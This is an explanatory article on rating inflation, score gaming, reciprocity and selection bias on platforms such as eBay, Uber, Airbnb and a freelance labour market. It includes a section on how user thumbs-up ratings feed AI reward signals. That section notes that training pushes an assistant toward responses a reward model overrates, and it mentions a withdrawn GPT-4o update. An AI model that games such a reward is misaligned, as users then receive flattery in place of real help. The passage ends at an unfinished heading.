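# Rating inflation, the gaming of customer-satisfaction scores, and what they imply for user feedback in AI training

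## What satisfaction scores measure and how close to the ceiling they sit

Rating inflation, which economists also call reputation inflation, is a rise in customer ratings caused by raters lowering their standards rather than by greater satisfaction. It is one of several reasons why star ratings, recommendation scores and platform reviews cluster near the top of their scales. Another is gaming, in which the rated party acts to raise the score without improving the quality of what is being rated. Both matter when people use scores to choose sellers, pay employees or dismiss drivers. They now also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers of AI assistants use thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from users to train and select models.

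### How firms compute the scores

The most familiar score is the average star rating. Each customer picks a number from one to five and the platform takes the mean, but platforms differ in how they calculate and display it. Uber shows a driver's average over the last 500 trips. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, by Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, reports that at the time of its data, Airbnb displayed a property's average only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half-star. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) examines an online labour market where employers score a freelancer on six weighted qualities and larger contracts count for more in the freelancer's overall average.

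Other scores count answers instead of averaging them. Percentage positive, the measure on eBay, is the share of feedback that buyers mark as positive. A top-box score is the share of respondents who choose the highest answer, so four stars out of five counts the same as one.

Fred Reichheld introduced the Net Promoter Score (NPS) in 2003. It is based on a single question: on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely are you to recommend the company to a friend? According to Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0*, customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 6 or less are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to 100.

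Suppose 100 customers answer. Forty give a 10, fifteen a 9, fifteen an 8, ten a 7, ten a 6 and ten a 2. That makes 55 promoters and 20 detractors, so the NPS is 35. The same answers have a mean of 8.05 out of 10 and a top-box score of 40%. If the ten customers who gave a 2 give a 6 instead, the mean rises to 8.45, but the NPS stays at 35 because a 6 still counts as a detractor. If instead ten of the customers who gave an 8 move up to 9, the mean rises only to 8.15, but the NPS rises to 45. A firm that manages by NPS therefore has more to gain from improving the scores of customers just below a cut-off than those of its angriest customers.

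### What hangs on a score

Buyers use scores to choose among sellers they have never met, and considerable money is at stake. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) cites earlier research showing that higher-rated restaurants and hotels tend to have higher revenue. On Airbnb, ratings also help determine where a listing appears in search results, so a host with a low score loses even some guests who would never have read the reviews.

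Platforms use scores to remove people. A Chicago taxi driver has to pass a two-week course and a licensing exam before starting work, whereas Uber does a much lighter check and relies on passengers to report on drivers afterwards. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) describes Uber's procedure in 2017. Drivers received a warning when their average fell below 4.6 and another when it fell below 4.5. Below 4.4, Uber stopped sending them trips until they passed a quality course, and drivers who stayed below 4.4 after that permanently lost access. A driver who got four stars from every passenger would have been far below the cutoff, even though most people would consider that a good rating. Airbnb has also removed more than half a million low-quality listings, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb’s Q4 Reacceleration Marks Strongest Growth in Two Years*.

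Companies usually use the score to judge staff. Two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 use the NPS, according to a Harvard Business Review article that Bain, a consultancy and co-owner of the NPS trademark, also publishes on its site. The same article criticizes some firms for tying the score to frontline employees' bonuses, which makes those employees care more about the number than about learning to serve customers better. People also dispute whether the NPS deserves its popularity even when bonuses don't depend on it.

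### How close to the ceiling

Compression means that scores crowd into a narrow band near the top of the scale, whatever the cause. On eBay, the median seller has 100% positive feedback and the seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%, so a seller with 98% is in the bottom tenth. Filippas and colleagues take these figures from work by Nosko and Tadelis on sellers in 2011 to 2014.

Passengers gave five stars to nearly 90% of the trips they rated on UberX, Uber's standard service, in Chicago in early 2017. They rated only 29.8% of the trips in the sample that Athey and colleagues analysed, down from about 60% under an earlier version of the app, which showed a rating screen after every ride.

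Zervas and colleagues found that 94% of Airbnb properties displayed 4.5 or 5 stars in 2015 and 91% in 2018. Later papers sometimes repeat this as "almost 95% of hosts", but the figure counts properties, and a host may have several. Rounding also raises it a little, since Airbnb displays an average of 4.25 as 4.5. Newer figures are no lower. On Airbnb's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Brian Chesky told investors that the core business averaged 4.8 out of 5 and the newer services and experiences 4.93, which he took as a sign of growth to come. Safari (2026), in *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation*, followed more than 200,000 Airbnb listings in 34 American markets, using a 2025 snapshot and another taken twelve months later, and the typical listing displayed between 4.5 and 5.0.

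On some platforms, scores are less crowded near the ceiling. Hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8 stars, and in 2015 only 26% of them reached 4.5. In the Yelp data that Stoikov and colleagues used, the average user rating was 3.79 and restaurant scores peaked at 4.0. BlaBlaCar, a French service on which private drivers sell seats for long journeys, falls between these and the more crowded platforms. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, calculated a mean grade of 4.6 there for 2017 to 2019 and judged that enough lower grades remained for the ratings to be informative. During those years BlaBlaCar replaced a thumbs-up-or-down scale with five stars and later changed the labels on its categories, and each change shifted the distribution of grades. A score depends partly on how the platform words the question, so comparing one platform's 4.6 with another's 3.8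 calls for caution.

### Five ways to reach the top

Ratings can be high because sellers provide better service to earn them, and there is some evidence that they do. On BlaBlaCar, 76% of drivers' first reviews are five-star, falling to roughly 60% once a driver is established. New drivers also charge less. Lambin and Palikot interpret this as deliberate investment in a reputation, though they concede that the raw pattern cannot prove it. Removing bad sellers also raises the average, even if the remaining sellers don't improve. Buyers' choices raise it too, because people mostly buy what they expect to like.

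Rating inflation, in the strict sense, is a rise in scores over time as customers lower their standards. A customer who is no happier than before gives five stars for what would once have earned four. Average scores on a number of marketplaces have climbed for years.

Pressure on raters can keep scores high even if standards never change. A guest who has stayed in someone's home may not want to embarrass the host, and a passenger may know that four stars could lose a driver work. Some of the harm from a bad rating falls back on the rater as guilt, complaints or retaliation, which Filippas and colleagues call the reflected cost. A constant reflected cost produces high scores but not rising ones, so evidence of pressure is not by itself evidence of inflation.

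Even when every rating is honest, selection bias distorts the overall score if the customers who respond differ from those who don't. Trustpilot, a review site, found that 88% of reviews of American insurers gave either one star or five, with five-star reviews at about 75% through much of 2024 and 2025. According to Carrier Management (2026), Trustpilot concluded that customers rarely have average feelings about their dealings with insurers. It also noted that the happiest and angriest customers are the most active reviewers, which explains the figures equally well, since customers with an uneventful policy have little reason to write a review.

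Gaming differs from the other causes in that the rated party starts it. Harvard Business Review lists employees who plead that they will lose their jobs without a 10, firms that offer free oil changes for one, and an insurer that never surveys customers whose claims it has denied. Pleading puts pressure on the rater, and the insurer's practice selects who gets surveyed, so gaming often works through the other causes. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models the incentive. Each seller begins with an honest rating and can pay to raise the displayed one, which is cheaper for some sellers than for others. The platform grants a bonus only to sellers displaying five stars, and as the bonus grows, more sellers move up to five. Those who arrive from lower honest ratings dilute the quality of the top category, while their departure doesn't change the mix of quality in the category they leave. With enough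 arrivals, a five-star seller can be less likely to be high quality than one with a lower rating. Buyers who understand this can discount the five stars, but the bonus still gives sellers a reason to move up.

### Why a single snapshot cannot separate them

Each row of the following table describes an invented firm with 100 customers. All five firms would report that 90% of their ratings are five-star.

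| Cause | What happened | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Better service | 90 customers are delighted, and everyone answers candidly | 90 of 100 |
| Lower standards | 70 are delighted; 20 are content and give five stars where they once gave four | 90 of 100 |
| Pressure | 70 are delighted; 20 are disappointed but give five stars to spare the worker | 90 of 100 |
| Selective answering | 60 are delighted, of whom 27 answer; 40 are not, of whom 3 answer | 27 of 30 |
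| Gaming | 72 are delighted; the firm sends no survey to 20 of the 28 who are not | 72 of 80 |

The row for selective answering roughly matches the proportions in the Chicago data. Of every 100 UberX trips, about 27 received five stars, 3 received fewer, and 70 received no rating. Even if every passenger who left a rating was candid, the share of all passengers who would have given five stars could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone do not narrow the range.

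Filippas and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the distribution of scores ought to look like, and comparing platforms only partly helps. Airbnb's ratings are higher than those of hotels on TripAdvisor, but much of the gap may come from the kind of place under review, since TripAdvisor's vacation rentals average 4.6 to 4.7 stars, close to Airbnb's 4.7. When Zervas and colleagues matched properties that appear on both sites, 14% more of them had 4.5 stars or above on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor. This comparison doesn't control for differences in guests or in review rules. Hosts and guests on Airbnb review each other, while anyone can review a hotel on TripAdvisor without proof of a stay. To separate the causes, researchers need more than the score at one point in time, such as the same score over several years, a second measure of satisfaction that carries less pressure, information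 about people who did not respond, or an experiment.

The ratings still carry some information. Using sensor data from drivers' phones, Athey and colleagues found that UberX passengers gave higher ratings to trips with less hard braking and less handling of the phone. But the signal was weak. Among drivers and riders with more than 20 trips, differences between drivers accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings and differences between riders for about 30%, so a rating depended more on the rider than on the driver. Most of the remaining variation had no identifiable source. On Airbnb, Safari found that the wording of past reviews predicted how a listing's rating would change over the next year, though a typical difference in warmth corresponded to only about a hundredth of a star. Guests apparently describe differences in their reviews that the compressed scores don't show.

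### Reward signals and user ratings in AI training

An AI assistant starts as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Further training shapes how it answers people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a request, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a computer program, the reward signal can come from an automatic test of whether the code runs. Advice, explanation and conversation can seldom be tested this way, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on people's judgments to predict which responses they would prefer. Training then pushes the assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores too highly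 by mistake.

User ratings can enter this process as explicit feedback, when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or as implicit feedback, which the developer infers from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the question or giving up. A developer can build the ratings into the reward signal, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025. It can also use them as a filter, training the next model to imitate the conversations that users liked. Or it can use ratings only to test the assistant before release, by giving two versions to different groups of users and launching the one with the higher approval. If approval means the share of thumbs-up among all thumbs, the score is a percentage positive like eBay's, and it leaves out every user who pressed neither button.

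## Why raters lower their standards over time

Filippas and colleagues looked for rating inflation in an online labour market with more than five million transactions, where employers hire freelancers to write software, design graphics or enter data. Average scores there rose by more than a star in under ten years. The researchers attribute over half of the rise to employers lowering their standards, though their explanation of why standards fell is weaker than their evidence that they did.

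### More than a star in a decade

Employers gave freelancers an average of 3.74 stars out of five at the beginning of 2007 and 4.85 by May 2016. Nearly half of the increase came in 2007. The share of contracts with five stars rose from 33% to 85% between the start and end of the data, although Filippas and colleagues at one point describe this as a six-year change. The share with three stars or fewer fell from nearly 30% at the start to less than 4% from 2014 to 2016.

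Selection bias is less of a worry here than on Uber, because 81.8% of the employers who could leave a rating did so. Average scores also rose on four other platforms, though only by a few tenths of a star: a rival labour market, a home-sharing platform, a marketplace for renting durable goods and a platform for local services in six American cities. On the local-services platform, the company assigns a provider to each customer, so customers cannot have raised the scores by learning whom to choose.

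Employers might also have become more satisfied, as freelancers gained experience, search tools improved and prices fell. A change in the mix of users or jobs cannot explain the rise in scores, because scores rose in much the same way among first-time employers, first-time freelancers, experienced users on both sides, contracts under $100, contracts over $1,000 and each of the two most common types of task. Better work across all these groups could still explain it, so the study needed a second measure of satisfaction.

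### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. Employers still left public star ratings for the same contracts, so the private answers can be compared directly with the public ratings.

| Private answer: hire again? | Share of employers | Of these, share giving 4.75 to 5 stars in public |
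|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers gave one of the two negative answers in private, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 28.4% gave at least four stars and 23.9% gave more than four. Hardly any employers praised a freelancer in private and criticized them in public.

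These employers were hiding dissatisfaction, but they account for only a small part of the compression. The table's figures imply that about one in twenty top-band public ratings came from an employer who had privately answered no. Most of the rest came from employers who said they would definitely hire the freelancer again.

The gap between public and private answers is evidence of inflation, and not just of pressure on raters, only if it changes over time. In June 2014 the platform replaced its private question with one that asked employers, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the freelancer to a friend or colleague, which is almost the wording of the Net Promoter Score. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts edged up, whereas better work should have raised both. Relative to their starting levels, the two had moved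 3.5 percentage points apart by February 2015.

Private scores could also have fallen because employers became stricter when giving them. Filippas and colleagues reject this explanation. They show that employers gave sensible reasons for their private scores and that the share who left one held steady at about 81%. Those checks address confusion and selection, but they don't directly test whether private standards changed.

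### Reading old standards off written reviews

The private scores cover only a short period, long after the steepest part of the rise. Written reviews go back to the beginning, and about 79% of employers who left a score also wrote something. The researchers expected the text to inflate less than the stars. A freelancer can object to four stars more easily than to a lukewarm tone, and the platform doesn't average the text or show it prominently to employers who are hiring.

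They trained a computer program to predict a review's star score from its words and short phrases, using 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of the data. They then used it to estimate the score that the employer who wrote each later review would have given by the standards of that first quarter. Actual scores rose from 3.96 in that quarter to 4.86 at the start of 2016, but predicted scores reached only 4.25. The change in wording accounts for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and they count the other 0.61 as inflation. When they trained the program on 10,555 reviews from a later period and adjusted its predictions to match the starting level, the final prediction was 4.35.

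In a simpler comparison that needs no program, they replaced names and places with placeholders, looked for sentences that appeared word for word in reviews from both 2008 and 2015, and found 7,300 matching pairs. The same sentence came with an average of 0.11 more stars in 2015. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

| Method | Rise in average score | Part counted as inflation | Inflation as a share of the rise |
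|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictions, trained on the earliest quarter | 0.90 stars | 0.61 stars | 67.7% |
| Text predictions, trained on a later period | 0.90 stars | 0.51 stars | 56.6% |
| Identical sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 0.21 stars | 0.11 stars | 52.3% |

The percentages do not all describe the same rise. The comparison of sentences starts in 2008, after the year in which scores climbed fastest.

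All three estimates depend on the words in reviews keeping their meaning. If employers now write "great" where they once wrote "good" for the same work, the method wrongly records an improvement by freelancers. There is some sign that the text has inflated in this way, since the wording of reviews became warmer during the months when private scores fell. The authors therefore call their estimates lower bounds.

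The method could overestimate inflation as well as underestimate it, because it assumes that employers who write the same words are equally satisfied in both periods. Short, formulaic reviews are common. Suppose some employers write "good job" whether they are fairly pleased or delighted, but give four stars in the first case and five in the second. If freelancers improve and more of these employers are delighted, the average score for "good job" reviews will rise even though nobody has lowered their standards. The method would count that real improvement as inflation.

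The gap between scores and written feedback could also have grown because employers who give high star ratings with only modest written praise replaced stricter ones. Among employers who had left feedback in early 2009, the gap showed no trend that would suggest this.

The estimate has changed between versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards, and the 2019 version attributed more than 50%. It seems safe to conclude that standards fell substantially, but it is hard to be more precise than "about half". Filippas goes further in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, where he says that five-star feedback has increased and that it is "not because people are more satisfied". His own estimates leave between a third and almost half of the rise to greater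 satisfaction.

### A rater who weighs honesty against harm

In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Employer and freelancer each have 14 days to rate the other, and the platform reveals both ratings together, so the pressure did not come from the threat of a bad rating in return. But an employer who leaves a bad rating still faces a reflected cost. The unhappy freelancer can complain, speak badly of the employer or refuse further work. Other freelancers can see how an employer has rated people in the past and may avoid one who rates harshly. The employer may also feel guilty about damaging someone's prospects.

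Filippas and colleagues built a model based on this cost. A share θ of freelancers is high-quality and produces good work with probability qH, while the rest are low-quality and do so with a smaller probability qL. After each job, the employer rates the freelancer "good" or "bad". The next employer sees only this latest rating and pays the expected value of the work of a freelancer with that rating. A bad rating therefore lowers the freelancer's next wage by Δw, the wage penalty.

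An employer who received good work always says so. After bad work, an honest rating brings the employer a benefit b, which might be the satisfaction of telling the truth or a reputation as a reliable reviewer. But it also causes the freelancer a loss Δw, and a fraction c of that loss falls back on the employer. The employer tells the truth only if b is greater than c × Δw, and otherwise rates bad work as good.

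The penalty depends on what other employers do. Let p be the share of employers who report bad work honestly, and let k be the share of all jobs that turn out badly, which is θ(1 − qH) + (1 − θ)(1 − qL). Working out how likely a freelancer with each rating is to be high-quality gives

Δw(p) = θ(1 − θ)(qH − qL)² / (k − pk²).

The market is in equilibrium when the share of honest employers equals the share for whom honesty pays at the resulting penalty. If F(x) is the share of employers whose c is no greater than x, the condition is

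p = F(b / Δw(p)).

Suppose half of 100 freelancers are high-quality and do a good job 90% of the time (qH = 0.9), while the rest do a good job 50% of the time (qL = 0.5). If each does one job, the high-quality freelancers do 45 good jobs and 5 bad ones on average, and the low-quality freelancers do 25 of each. If every employer rates honestly, 70% of ratings are good. High-quality freelancers earn 45 of the 70 good ratings, so the next employer expects a freelancer with a good rating to do good work about 76% of the time. They get only 5 of the 30 bad ratings, so the next employer expects good work from a freelancer with a bad rating about 57% of the time. The difference, 0.19, is the wage penalty.

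Now let b be 0.1 and let c be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an employer with a c of 0.8, honesty would bring a benefit of 0.1 but a reflected cost of about 0.15, so this employer hides the bad work. At a penalty of 0.19, honesty is worthwhile only for employers with a c below 0.525. But as employers start to lie, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of quality and the penalty shrinks, which makes honesty worthwhile again for some of them. The market settles where about 61% of employers are honest and the penalty is 0.16. Good ratings have then risen from 70% to about 82%, though the freelancers' work hasn't changed. If b were 0.05, only 34% of employers would be honest and 90% of ratings would be good.

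### Where the model and the explanation part ways

A constant reflected cost cannot make scores keep rising, so the paper argues informally that the same low score becomes more harmful as other scores go up. Two stars is a poor score when the market average is 3.7, but it could deter future employers altogether when the average is 4.85. Raters who notice this become more reluctant to give two stars, which makes low scores even rarer and more harmful.

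That is plausible, but the opposite happens in the model with two ratings. In the example, the penalty falls from 0.19 to 0.16 as lying spreads. A bad rating still proves bad work, so it hurts the freelancer's credibility as much as before, while a good rating helps less. Ratings inflate in the model because every employer starts out honest and many then find that they are better off lying. The shrinking penalty slows this inflation, and ratings adjust once to a new level, whereas the verbal account describes a spiral.

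In a December 2020 revision, Filippas and colleagues address this by adding a disastrous outcome that only low-quality freelancers can produce and that employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary bad work, disasters make up more of the remaining bad ratings, so a bad rating becomes stronger evidence that a freelancer is low-quality. But a good rating can become weaker evidence of high quality at the same time, so the penalty may not rise. Suppose that in the example above, low-quality freelancers produce a disaster in 20% of jobs and ordinary bad work in 30%. The penalty is proportional to the difference in the chance of being high-quality between freelancers with good ratings and those with bad ones. This difference is 47.6 percentage points when everyone is honest, 46.9 when half of employers hide ordinary bad work, and 55.6 when all of them do. With these numbers, the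 spiral begins only after lying has become common.

Another difficulty is how scores reach equilibrium. The paper describes scores that climb quickly and then flatten, as they did in the data. But if every employer responded at once to the previous round's penalty, good ratings in the example would overshoot, jumping to 84% before slipping back to 81%. The honest share would fall from 100% to 52.5%, rebound to 63.2% and then approach 61% in smaller and smaller swings.

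This doesn't happen in the paper's model because only employers who have just received bad work reconsider how they rate. In the example, that is 30% of employers in each round. The share of employers who rate honestly then falls smoothly from 100% to 86%, 77%, 71% and 67% on its way to 61%, which resembles the observed pattern. The paper's proof mistakenly treats the penalty as smaller when more employers are honest, the opposite of what its formula implies. The smooth decline actually comes from employers being slow to change their habits.

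Slow habits don't easily explain why first-time employers' ratings rose along much the same path as everyone else's, since these employers had no earlier bad experience on the platform to learn from. They may have learned the usual standard from the scores on freelancers' profiles. If so, the verbal explanation fits them better than the model does.

The December 2020 revision keeps the argument for smooth convergence in an appendix, but adds that this argument leaves out other influences, such as low-quality workers dropping out after bad feedback. The claims about causes have also become more modest. In 2017 the authors presented inflation as the equilibrium outcome of their model. In the abstract of the 2022 *Marketing Science* article, Filippas and colleagues concentrate on separating inflation from improvement and say only that they "consider the likely causes".

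A competing explanation is that individual reviewers change with experience. According to *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, an exploratory study of one platform community, newcomers inflate their ratings relatively little. As they get to know the community, they begin to return favours with high scores, and they later become more candid because they want to help the community as a whole. On a young platform, this cycle could raise the average rating as newcomers start returning favours, then lower it as veterans accumulate. It is less convincing for the labour market, again because first-time employers there became more generous too.

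### When private scores became public

The labour market's managers found that private scores were more informative than public stars and, according to Filippas and colleagues, believed they had solved rating inflation. In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a new figure for each freelancer's public profile. To protect employers, it updated the figure only after five new scores arrived, so that freelancers could not tell which employer had given which score.

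The change helps separate two parts of the reflected cost, fear of retaliation and reluctance to do harm. Filippas and colleagues reasoned that employers who feared only retaliation would stay candid, because an angry freelancer would not know whom to blame, but that employers who disliked doing harm would give higher scores, because a low score could now lose a freelancer work.

The scores began to rise immediately. This could have meant that the new figure was helping employers find better freelancers, so the written reviews again served as a check. A program trained on reviews from before the change predicted the private score from the text. Predicted scores stayed roughly level after March 2015 while actual scores rose. Across almost 900,000 contracts, the gap widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. In the paper's preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings with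 the same employer's earlier ones, the gap widened by about 0.07 points at once and then by 0.011 points a month.

At that rate, Filippas and colleagues calculated, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years. This assumes steady growth, though they expect growth to slow near the top. The effect was also small, about 8% of a standard deviation in the gap. Private scores had averaged about 9 out of 10 even when only the platform could see them, so most of the clustering near the top cannot have come from fear of consequences for the freelancer.

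The episode shows that hiding the rater's identity does not stop inflation when the score still affects somebody's livelihood. It is weaker evidence that guilt caused the inflation. Filippas and colleagues point out that freelancers may have started telling employers that the private scores now counted, which would have pressured employers or made them more aware of the harm a low score could do. The anonymity was also incomplete, because five identical scores at the very top or bottom of the scale would reveal what each employer had given. The platform also made the change for everyone at once, so no employers remained on the old system for comparison.

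### Ratings that matter and ratings that inform

The wage penalty exists because employers use ratings to decide whom to hire and how much to pay. Without it, raters would have no reason to be lenient, but their ratings would also have no effect on hiring or pay. Filippas and colleagues describe this as a tension between ratings being consequential and being informative. In their model, a platform can encourage honesty by raising b or lowering c. Reducing the penalty would also work but would defeat the purpose of collecting ratings.

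On the labour market, scores became less informative as they rose. In quarterly estimates by Filippas and colleagues, the share of variation in scores that differences between freelancers did not explain rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016. The calculation assumes that the spread of freelancers' true abilities stayed the same. If weak freelancers left and the rest became more alike, the unexplained share would have grown even if standards had not changed.

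Inflation on a scale with a fixed maximum loses information, because scores that would once have been fours become indistinguishable from other fives. Buyers could correct for inflation if it added half a star to every score, but scores cannot rise past the maximum. When a third of contracts earn five stars, learning whether a particular contract did so conveys about 0.92 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. When 85% earn them, it conveys 0.61 bits. Adding a higher mark to the scale would help until scores crowded around the new top.

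The benefit of honesty may also vary, though the model treats it as constant. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) studied eBay sellers with good records. After such a seller received a negative rating, later buyers became more likely to leave a rating, and the increase was larger among those who had had a bad experience. One candid rating can apparently make others feel that theirs is worth giving, which would work against inflation.

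If reflected cost drives inflation, ratings should rise less where raters have no personal contact with whoever they are rating. Filippas and colleagues point to Yelp and film reviews, where scores are lower and more spread out, and to studies finding that Amazon product reviews become more negative over time. Ratings of Amazon's independent sellers have fallen too. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Makes Bad Seller Reviews Worse*, positive feedback in the United States fell from 92.1% in 2020 to 84.7% over the latest twelve months it measured. In Germany it fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while in Australia it rose from 78.6% to 84.5%. Scores can therefore fall for years on a very large marketplace where most buyers never meet the seller, although this doesn't prove that Amazon's customers kept their standards, since sellers may have got worse in most countries.

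## Reciprocity and social pressure between rater and rated

On eBay and Airbnb, the two sides of a transaction have been able to rate each other. A buyer considering a bad rating may soften it or leave none for fear that the seller will retaliate. Both platforms eventually changed their rules to stop retaliation. Scores stayed close to the maximum afterwards, so fear of retaliation can explain only a small part of why they cluster there.

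### Waiting for the other side on eBay

Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could react to the first rating. Buyers usually had more to complain about, because they paid before the seller shipped anything. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007.

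About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers were more likely to wait for the other side to rate first, rating 87.4% of the time when the buyer had already rated and 51.4% otherwise. The difference was much smaller for buyers, who rated 74.1% of the time when the seller had already rated and 68.4% otherwise.

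The order in which buyers and sellers rated each other also affected the ratings they gave. Bolton and colleagues measured agreement between the two ratings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rank transactions identically and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Some agreement is normal because a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides, but that doesn't explain why agreement depended so heavily on who rated first.

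When both sides left negative feedback, the seller rated second in more than 85% of transactions. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. When only the buyer left negative feedback, the buyer rated second in more than 70% of cases, after the seller had already rated and could no longer retaliate.

Buyer and seller left each other bad feedback in only about 1% of the transactions in which both rated. But the threat of retaliation may have kept many more buyers quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. In one sample, only 1.4% of the ratings American buyers left were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. The estimate depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, and a mildly dissatisfied buyer may not think a negative rating is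 fair.

Reciprocity was also useful to eBay. Sellers often promised positive feedback to buyers who left it first, so many satisfactory sales were recorded. Removing every chance to reciprocate might have prevented retaliation, but it might also have lost those ratings.

### A laboratory market with three sets of rules

Bolton and colleagues compared two possible fixes. One was blind feedback, which stays hidden until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed. The other kept the existing system and added a rating that only buyers could give.

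Evidence from other websites was hard to interpret. Buyers on MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace with blind feedback, gave bad ratings 18.7% of the time, but this may partly reflect worse postal and payment services in Brazil. When RentACoder, a market for programming work, switched from open to blind feedback in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings didn't change significantly.

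The researchers therefore set up a laboratory market with 192 students, each of whom traded under one set of rules for 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for a seller's good. The winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose a quality q between 0 and 1. A buyer who valued the good at v and paid p earned qv − p, while the seller earned p − 100q. If the value was 200 and the price was 150, full quality earned each side 50, while zero quality earned the seller 150 and cost the buyer 150. Sellers thus had reason to cheat unless a bad reputation would reduce later bids. Buyers could not misbehave, so a seller who left negative feedback had no legitimate complaint.

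| | eBay's old rules | Blind feedback | Added buyer-only rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left feedback | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ordinary feedback | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with ten more positives than negatives | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in efficiency over the old rules | – | 16%, not statistically significant | 27% |

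For goods of the same quality and price, buyers who left feedback were about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative under either new system. The difference came from middling goods, since buyers praised perfect goods and criticized terrible ones under all three systems. Without the adjustment for quality and price, bad ratings didn't increase significantly. Sellers under the new systems tended to deliver better goods, so buyers had less to complain about.

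Buyer-only rating performed better overall in the experiment, with higher efficiency and only a small loss of participation. The experiment may also have overstated how well blind feedback works, because it left out a tactic available on real platforms. A seller who expects a bad rating can refuse to rate the buyer, which keeps the buyer's complaint hidden until the deadline while the seller goes on trading.

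### What eBay changed

eBay introduced the buyer-only ratings in spring 2007. Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after ten ratings, so they could not tell who had marked them down.

Some buyers used the new detailed ratings to complain in secret. About 15% of buyers whose detailed ratings averaged one star still left positive public feedback, as did 30% of those whose ratings averaged two. Sellers retaliated 47% of the time when buyers gave one star and negative public feedback, but only 0.4% of the time when buyers gave one star and positive public feedback.

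But fewer than 2% of buyers' detailed ratings averaged one or two stars. Even if 30% of these buyers hid their dissatisfaction by leaving positive public feedback, they would have raised the share of positive feedback by less than 0.6 percentage points. This estimate excludes buyers who were too worried to leave any feedback, because eBay accepted detailed ratings only alongside public feedback.

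Traders could also agree to withdraw feedback after a dispute. In *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015) quote a columnist who advised sellers to answer a negative rating with one of their own before negotiating, because it "gives you leverage". Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who hadn't responded. The retaliating sellers were less likely to get one, however, perhaps because retaliation made buyers angrier. By the time the researchers collected the data, withdrawal and other procedures had removed about 16% of buyers' negative ratings, but the share of positive feedback had risen only from 96.8% to 97.2%.

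In May 2008 eBay allowed sellers to leave only positive feedback or none, saying that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 accounts through the change. Public feedback became more negative at first, as expected if buyers had been holding back. But the anonymous detailed ratings, whose rules had not changed, rose by about 0.06 stars from an average of 4.71. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars and the others 0.03, though some of that difference could come from sellers recovering after an unlucky run.

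Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues conclude that sellers improved their service once buyers could complain safely. This assumes that buyers kept the same standards for the detailed ratings. Gradual inflation probably doesn't explain the rise, because these ratings had shown no upward trend before May 2008 and began rising soon afterwards. However, buyers who could now complain in public may have become gentler in private, which is harder to rule out.

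The public scores also recovered. Accounts in the sample averaged 99.5% positive feedback in the year after the change, up from 98.0% in the year before. Part of this increase was automatic, because many of these accounts also bought goods and eBay now let sellers give buyers only positive feedback.

### Hiding reviews on Airbnb

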